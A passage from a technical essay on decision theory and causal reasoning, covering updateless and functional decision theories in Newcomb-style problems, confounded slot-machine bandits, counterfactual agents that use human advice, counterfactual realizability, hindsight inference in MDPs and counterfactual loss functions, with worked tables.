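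These theories also need different evidence. To apply evidential decision theory, one can watch similar agents and record their choices and winnings. For causal decision theory, MacDermott and colleagues propose assigning actions to similar agents at random, in a way the predictor could not foresee. Agents told to take one box and agents told to take both would then find the million equally often, so those told to take both would leave with 1,000 more on average. A planner that learns from a record of ordinary choices could conclude that one box is better, while a planner that learns from unpredictable random exploration would prefer both.

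### Boxes with open lids

In a variant, both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take that box alone *on seeing it full*. The agent's rule now has two inputs, so there are four helper copies to score:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | 990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | 990,000 |
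| Take both | Take both | 11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | 10,010 |

Under the best rule, an agent who sees the million leaves the other $1,000 behind. Evidential and causal decision theorists both take the two boxes instead. Once they have seen the contents, their act gives no further evidence about the prediction, and taking both boxes certainly gains them $1,000. Yet if they could bind themselves before the predictor acted, either would commit to taking only one box when they see the million. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory *updateless* if it chooses a rule rather than an act and does not condition on what the agent observes. They point out that both changes are necessary. An agent who has seen the million and asks which rule is best given that observation will still take both boxes.

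The predictor has to respond to the rule because the act itself could be impossible to predict correctly. If the agent takes one box only when the second box is empty, a predictor that fills the box when it expects the agent to take one box will always be wrong. If the prediction depended on the act, the diagram would contain a loop from the act to the prediction and back. Making the rule a separate node avoids this loop, because the prediction can depend on the rule and the act on the prediction.

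### Whose rule changes

Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with the same source code. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. An intervention on the agent's rule could be physical or logical. A physical intervention changes what the code compiles to only in the agent's machine, so the twin's rule stays the same. A logical intervention changes what the code compiles to everywhere, so the twin's rule changes too.

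Functional decision theory uses the logical reading. MacDermott and colleagues therefore separate the choice between act and rule from the choice of what counts as causation, which gives six theories:

| Theory | What the agent does in the graph | Closed box | Open boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Conditions on the act and observations | One | Both | Cooperate |
| Causal | Sets the act, conditions on observations | Both | Both | Defect |
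| Updateful functional | As causal, with logical causation | One | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | Conditions on the rule | One | One | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | Sets the rule | One | One | Defect |
| Functional | Sets the rule, with logical causation | One | One | Cooperate |

Functional decision theory does well in all three problems, but nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would find out what follows from a logical intervention. MacDermott and colleagues suggest updateless evidential decision theory as a probable substitute, because it needs only observed associations between rules and outcomes. The two theories appear to disagree only in cases that some philosophers consider badly defined. In one such case, a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and an evidential reasoner might treat not smoking as good news even though it does not prevent cancer.

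### What Holtman's renaming would change

The wording of Holtman's definition has a similar effect without a separate node for the rule. To make the helper copy, the analyst replaces *every* π* in the diagram with π′, which would include any outside the decision nodes. The definition does not mention predictors, so what follows is an inference from the text.

Suppose a diagram of Newcomb's problem has a round node whose value is the function π*, with an arrow from that node to a prediction that is right 99% of the time. Renaming π* changes this node as well as the decision. Taking one box then has an expected payoff of 990,000, compared with 11,000 for taking both, so the optimal policy takes one box. If the diagram instead gives the closed box a fixed probability of holding the million, renaming does not change that probability, and taking both boxes yields 1,000 more whatever the probability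 is.

The twin's node works the same way. If it carries π*, the twin changes along with the agent in every copy, so the best rule is to cooperate. The best rule is to defect if the node instead carries a fixed function under a different name, even if that function happens to be the same as the agent's.

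## A gambler's first impulse: counterfactual decision rules

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor links the agent's choice to the payoff. A common cause can also link them, when whatever draws the agent towards an option also affects how well that option turns out. The agent's attraction to an option is then evidence about the payoffs. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, propose a decision rule that uses this evidence by choosing the action with the best expected outcome, given the action the agent was about to take.

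### Two slot machines

A casino installs two models of slot machine, M1 and M2. Half of its gamblers are drunk, and the lights on the machines blink half the time. The casino has found that these two facts together determine which machine a gambler heads for, although the gamblers don't know this. The machines can sense whether a gambler is drunk, and they set the chance of winning to match:

| | Sober, steady lights | Sober, blinking lights | Drunk, steady lights | Drunk, blinking lights |
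|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambler heads for | M1 | M2 | M2 | M1 |
| Chance of winning on M1 | 10% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Chance of winning on M2 | 50% | 10% | 20% | 40% |

The law requires slot machines to pay out at least 30% of the time. State inspectors recruit gamblers from the casino floor, pay them to play one of two machines, picked at random, and find that each pays out exactly 30% of the time. Yet gamblers who play the machine they head for win only 15% of the time, whichever machine it is.

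If X is the machine and Y = 1 is a win, then P(Y = 1 | X) is 0.15 for both machines and P(Y = 1 | do(X)) is 0.30 for both. Evidential decision theory ranks the machines by the first probability and causal decision theory by the second, so a gambler with no other information would be indifferent under either theory. Standard bandit algorithms try the machines repeatedly and favour the one that has paid out more. In simulations by Bareinboim and colleagues, these algorithms did no better than choosing a machine at random.

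The gambler's impulse does indicate which machine pays better on average. Someone heading for M1 is either sober with steady lights or drunk with blinking lights, and the two cases are equally likely. M1 pays 10% in the first case and 20% in the second, for an average of 15%. M2 pays 50% and 40%, for an average of 45%. For someone heading for M2, the averages are reversed, so every gambler should play the machine they were not heading for.

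In symbols, the rule is to choose

argmax over a of E(Y_{X=a} | X = x),

where x is the machine the gambler was about to play and Y_{X=a} is the result they would have had on machine a. When a and x differ, this is a counterfactual in the strict sense, because it concerns what M2 would have paid to people who in fact play M1.

### The impulse as an observed node

The same policy follows from Holtman's definition if the diagram gives the impulse its own node. Drunkenness and the lights have arrows to the impulse and to the payoff, the act has an arrow to the payoff, and an information link runs from the impulse to the act. With two possible impulses and two machines there are four decision rules, as in the umbrella problem, and four helper copies to score:

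| Rule | Heading for M1 (0.5) | Heading for M2 (0.5) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the impulse | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Always play M1 | 15% | 45% | 30% |
| Always play M2 | 45% | 15% | 30% |
| Defy the impulse | 45% | 45% | 45% |

Scoring these copies requires no strict counterfactuals, because a gambler can head for M1 but play M2 once the impulse and the act are separate nodes. The counterfactual quantity becomes the average result of playing M2 among gamblers who were heading for M1, which an experiment can measure. Evidential and causal decision theory also agree once the gambler observes the impulse, since the act then gives no further information about drunkenness or the lights.

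Knowing the impulse raises the gambler's best win rate from 30% to 45%, so its value of information is 15 percentage points. A gambler who could see only the lights would play M2 when they are steady and M1 when they blink, and win 35% of the time. Knowing only whether one is drunk has no value, because both machines pay out 30% of the time whether the gambler is drunk or sober. Knowing both the lights and drunkenness gives a 45% win rate, the same as knowing the impulse alone.

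Defying the impulse is best here because the casino set its payouts against the gamblers. Under the same rule, following the impulse is best in the first section's example of a drug that helps only patients with a natural resistance. Suppose a health official can see which patients the physicians intend to treat, but not their blood pressure. Of the patients the physicians would treat, 74% survive with the drug and about 60% would survive without it. Of the others, about 5% would survive with the drug and 32% survive without it. The official should let the physicians do as they intend, which gives a survival rate of 44%, compared with 40% if nobody gets the drug.

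### Catching the impulse before the act

To use the rule, someone has to record the impulse before the agent acts. Bareinboim and colleagues propose interrupting the agent just before it carries out its choice and recording that choice as its intention. While the agent is still learning, it can then randomise the act separately for each intention. The inspectors could not discover the 45% from their experiment, because they recorded which machine people played but not which one they had been heading for.

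Half of the necessary figures are available without any experiment. The expected result of following an impulse is simply the win rate of people who follow it, which an observer on the casino floor can count. With only two actions, arithmetic supplies the rest. The inspectors' 30% for M2 is an average over people heading for M2, who win 15% of the time on it, and people heading for M1, whose win rate q is unknown:

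0.30 = ½ · 0.15 + ½ · q,

which gives q = 0.45. With three machines this no longer works, because the equation for each machine has two unknowns, one for each group heading elsewhere.

Observation and experiment can also favor different machines. In a second set of payouts from the same paper, observation favors M1, because people who choose M1 win 40% of the time and people who choose M2 win 15%. Experiment favors M2, which pays 37.5% when a coin flip assigns the machines, compared with 35% for M1. By the same arithmetic, people heading for M1 would win 60% of the time on M2, and people heading for M2 would win 30% of the time on M1. Both groups should therefore switch, which gives an overall win rate of 45%.

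The simulations suggest that most of the gain comes from adding the impulse as an observation to an ordinary bandit problem. Over 1,000 rounds in the first casino, Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm, won about 150 fewer times than the best policy. With the impulse as an input, the same algorithm won about 11 fewer. A version that also started from the win rates on the casino floor and favoured the option that looked better won about 1 fewer.

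Bareinboim and colleagues reply in a footnote that the impulse is not interchangeable with other observations, because not every variable is equally suitable for removing the effect of hidden causes. For example, when the lights are steady, people on M1 win 10% of the time and people on M2 win 20%, because the first group is sober and the second is drunk. If gamblers chose machines at random under steady lights, they would win 25% of the time on M1 and 35% on M2. An agent that borrowed win rates from the casino floor would therefore start with false estimates if it used the lights as its input, but correct ones if it used the impulse.

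The method also assumes that defying the impulse doesn't change what causes it. A gambler who defies it every night may start to have an impulse to play the machine that pays 45%. Defying that new impulse would send the gambler back to the machine that pays 15%.

### An adviser who does worse than chance

The impulse may belong to someone other than the agent. *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) considers an automated agent that takes over from a human but can still see what the human would have done. The paper calls it a *counterfactual agent* if it uses this information and an *experimental agent* if it doesn't.

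In their example, a patient regularly visits a physician, who measures the level of a hormone and decides whether to give a drug. The physician also notices the patient's mood and knows whether the patient is rich or poor, and both affect how well the drug works. A hospital wants to automate the decision. Its agent knows exactly how all these factors affect health, but for privacy reasons it cannot observe mood or wealth. The table gives the chance that the patient is healthy after a visit, calculated from the paper's figures:

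| | Low hormone level | High hormone level |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the physician | 25% | 15% |
| Ignore the physician | 55% | 45% |
| Do the opposite | 85% | 75% |

An agent that ignores the physician gets the same immediate result with or without the drug. It can do slightly better than chance by steering the patient towards a low hormone level, but in the simulations its total was almost the same as random treatment's. The best policy is to always do the opposite of what the physician recommends.

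The physician's advice is useful even though it is worse than a coin toss, just as the forecast that was right 20% of the time was as valuable as one that was right 80% of the time. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the best counterfactual agent never does worse than the best experimental one, and that the advice adds nothing if the human's decision depends only on variables the agent can observe. Even an agent that knows the environment perfectly can benefit from the human's advice, because it still lacks the facts of the present case.

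Standard methods for Markov decision processes (MDPs) can find the best policy if the hidden factors are drawn afresh at every step and affect only the human's choice, the reward and the next state. The problem is then an MDP whose state is the pair of observed state and advice. In the hospital example there are four such pairs, and the Bellman equation applies to them as usual.

The example meets this condition because it draws mood and wealth anew before each visit. A real patient's wealth isn't redrawn at random between appointments. If wealth persisted in the example, earlier advice would contain information about the present patient, so the agent would need more than the current hormone level and advice. It would face a partially observed problem and, like the owner of the tree that may be rotten, would have to keep a belief about the hidden factors.

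Using the advice can even complicate a simple problem. Zhang and Bareinboim describe an environment in which hidden factors also affect the current state. The environment is an MDP for an agent that ignores the human's advice, but if the agent uses the advice, the current state and advice are not a sufficient summary of the history, because earlier advice can still be informative.

Asking a physician at every visit defeats part of the purpose of automation. The paper therefore also considers an agent that can use the advice for only a limited share of its running time. In the hospital simulation, the agent achieved about 11%, 46% and 88% of the gain from constant advice under limits of 10%, 50% and 90%. Finding the best policy under such a limit is harder than solving an ordinary MDP, because when the agent doesn't look at a recommendation, it must act the same way whatever that recommendation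 is.

### Which counterfactuals an experiment can sample

Recording an impulse and then randomising the act produces data on a quantity from the third level of the causal hierarchy. Many people think experiments cannot measure such quantities. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Realizability and Decision-Making*, ask which other third-level quantities experiments can measure. They call a distribution *realizable* if some sequence of physical actions produces a random sample from it in every model that fits the causal diagram.

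The limit comes from the assumption that a *unit*, such as a patient or a round on a slot machine, can go through each causal mechanism at most once. For example, an antidote does not return a patient to their state before taking the drug, because they may have developed a tolerance.

An ordinary randomised experiment erases the unit's natural choice, whereas *counterfactual randomisation* keeps it and changes only the value that some later mechanism receives. This makes the casino experiment realizable, because the gambler's tendencies produce an impulse once and the machine then pays out once, on whichever act the experimenter assigns. The joint distribution of what M1 and M2 would have paid in the same round is not realizable, because the payout mechanism would have to run twice.

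In one of their examples, which involves no impulse, government auditors want to know whether a system that issues speeding tickets from traffic footage responds to the colour of a car. Colour might matter indirectly, if people who buy red cars drive faster, or directly, if the system treats red cars more harshly at the same speed. To isolate the direct effect, the auditors need to know how the system would treat a blue car's driving if the car looked red, so they edit the colour in the video and leave the driving unchanged. Each mechanism runs only once, with the driver choosing a speed in a blue car and the system processing footage that shows a red one.

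This is possible because the ticketing system is the only relevant thing that receives the colour through the pixels. Suppose instead that a noisy colour detector supplied a single reading to both the ticketing system and an insurer. Nobody could observe both how the ticketing system would respond to a red car and how the insurer would respond to the same car in blue, because the detector would have to process the car twice. Raghavan and Bareinboim give an algorithm that finds all such conflicts from the diagram and a list of the available physical actions, and they prove it is complete.

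They also turn realizable quantities into decision strategies, and prove that the best realizable counterfactual strategy does at least as well as any strategy based on ordinary interventions. The four copies show why this holds for the recorded impulse. A gambler who observes the impulse can still use the constant rules, so observing it can't lower the maximum. In two simulated problems, one about sentencing and one about surveillance, the regret of the interventional strategy kept growing at a constant rate, while that of the counterfactual strategy levelled off.

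The theorem doesn't guarantee a positive gain, and the comparison ignores the burden of interrupting people and recording their intentions. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* describes the criterion as one for agents that have biases and operate in adversarial environments. The casino fits this description because someone had studied the gamblers' habits and set the payouts accordingly.

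### The best action in hindsight

The gambler knows the impulse before acting, but other evidence about a particular case arrives only after the act, when the outcome is known. One can then ask which policy would have been best in that episode. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) study this question in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, mainly to explain how a past course of treatment or control could have gone better.

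They illustrate it with an MDP that has three states and two actions. The reward is 0 in s0, 2 in s1 and 1 in s2. The action makes a difference only in s0:

| Action in s0 | Next state s0 (reward 0) | Next state s1 (reward 2) | Next state s2 (reward 1) | Expected reward in the next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| a1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 1.02 |

The ordinary optimal policy is to choose a0 everywhere. Suppose the agent chose a0 in s0 and was unlucky, so it stayed in s0 and earned nothing. With the same background noise, a0 would certainly have led to s0 again. Because a1 had some chance of leading elsewhere, it is the best action in hindsight.

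Even someone who knows every probability in the MDP can't tell how likely a1 was to succeed. Suppose that nature draws one of 100 tickets, each specifying where a0 and a1 would lead. The MDP determines that 10 tickets send a0 to s0 and that 8 send a1 to s0, but not how many do both. The episode shows only that nature drew one of the 10 tickets that send a0 to s0. Anywhere from 0 to 8 of those also send a1 to s0, so a1 would have led to a better state on at least two of them.

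With no further assumptions, the expected reward from a1 in hindsight is therefore between 0.2 and 2. The upper limit applies if all ten tickets send a1 to s1. To narrow this range, Lally and colleagues add two assumptions about the causal model:

- *Counterfactual stability.* The outcome changes from the observed one to another only if switching actions raises the probability of the other by a larger factor. Going from a0 to a1 multiplies the probability of s0 by 0.8 and that of s1 by 0.2, so an agent that ended up in s0 would not have reached s1.
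- *Counterfactual monotonicity.* Observing an outcome can't make it less likely under the alternative action than it ordinarily is, and an outcome that was possible but did not occur can't become more likely. The probability of s2 under a1 is therefore at most 0.82.

Together these put the probability of s0 under a1 between 0.18 and 0.80, and that of s2 between 0.20 and 0.82. The expected reward is then between 0.20 and 0.82. In this example the assumptions don't affect the decision, because in every model the expected reward from a1 is higher than the 0 from a0. The assumptions are open to doubt, but Lally and colleagues defend them as reasonable, and also give formulas that don't use them for cases where an expert thinks they don't apply.

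Most earlier work avoided ranges by assuming a single causal model, usually Gumbel-max. This gives one figure for each probability, but another model that fits the MDP equally well would give a different one. Lally and colleagues instead choose the policy with the best worst case across all the permitted models. They tested it on simulated navigation, sepsis treatment and aircraft control. Their policy's average worst-case value was higher than the Gumbel-max policy's in every environment, though on some episodes the Gumbel-max policy did better on average. Their method needs exact transition probabilities, which a planner with a learned model doesn't have.

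A hindsight policy doesn't apply to the next episode, which has a newly drawn ticket. An agent that switched to a1 because of its bad luck would lose 0.38 on average. The policy also can't be an ordinary decision rule in an influence diagram, because it would need an information link from the outcome back to the action that caused it, creating a loop.

Hindsight can still help evaluate an untried policy. Averaged over all 100 tickets, the hindsight probabilities for a1 return to 0.08, 0.10 and 0.82, no matter how the tickets are matched. Records made under one policy can therefore help estimate how another would perform. In a navigation test, the new policy's true value fell between the averaged lower and upper limits.

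### Losses that count the options not taken

The gambler cares only about winning and uses the impulse to that end. The objective itself can also depend on counterfactuals, as in the losses that Koch and Imai study. Such a loss can change which rule is optimal even when the decision-maker observes nothing new.

In one of their examples, a physician chooses between no treatment, a standard treatment and a more invasive experimental one. A death counts as a loss of 1, and each treatment has a cost. There is also a penalty for overtreatment, which applies once for each milder option that would have kept the patient alive. Suppose 60% of patients survive untreated and 90% survive with the experimental treatment, the standard and experimental treatments cost 0.02 and 0.05, and each penalty is 0.2. The expected losses then depend on how good the standard treatment is:

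| Option | Standard treatment saves 60% | Standard treatment saves 70% |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Standard treatment | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Experimental treatment | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Without the penalties, the experimental treatment would be best in both columns, with a loss of 0.15. The penalties leave it best in the first column but make no treatment best in the second, where the standard treatment works better, even though the standard treatment is never the best option itself. No ordinary loss can produce this change, because an option's ordinary loss depends only on that option's own results, and the results of no treatment and of the experimental treatment are the same in both columns. One may see this as a proper concern about overtreatment or as a reason to distrust the objective.

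With only two options, some ordinary loss always ranks policies the same way as a counterfactual loss. For example, penalising the treatment of each patient who would have survived without it gives the same ranking as an equal bonus for each patient who survives untreated.

The calculation in the table needs only three survival rates, one for each option. A randomized trial can estimate all three, although no patient receives more than one treatment. These rates are enough because the loss is additive, with a separate term for each option's outcome. Koch and Imai also allow an extra term that combines several outcomes, as long as it doesn't depend on the decision. Such a term adds the same unknown amount to every policy's loss, so data still determine which policy is better and by how much.

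Holtman's helper copies can handle an additive loss with one adjustment. The copy in which every patient gets the experimental treatment contains no outcomes for the other two options, so the analyst can take the missing survival rates from those options' copies and include the expected penalties in the payoff.

No such adjustment is available for the doctor in the umbrella section, who thinks killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. Suppose it is twice as bad, and 60% of patients survive with a treatment and 50% without it. Let h be the share of patients whom the treatment would kill and who would otherwise live. The treatment would then save a share of h + 0.1. Treating everyone has an expected loss of 2h, and treating nobody has an expected loss of h + 0.1, so the doctor should treat only if h is below 0.1. Given the two survival rates, h could be anything from 0 to 0.4.
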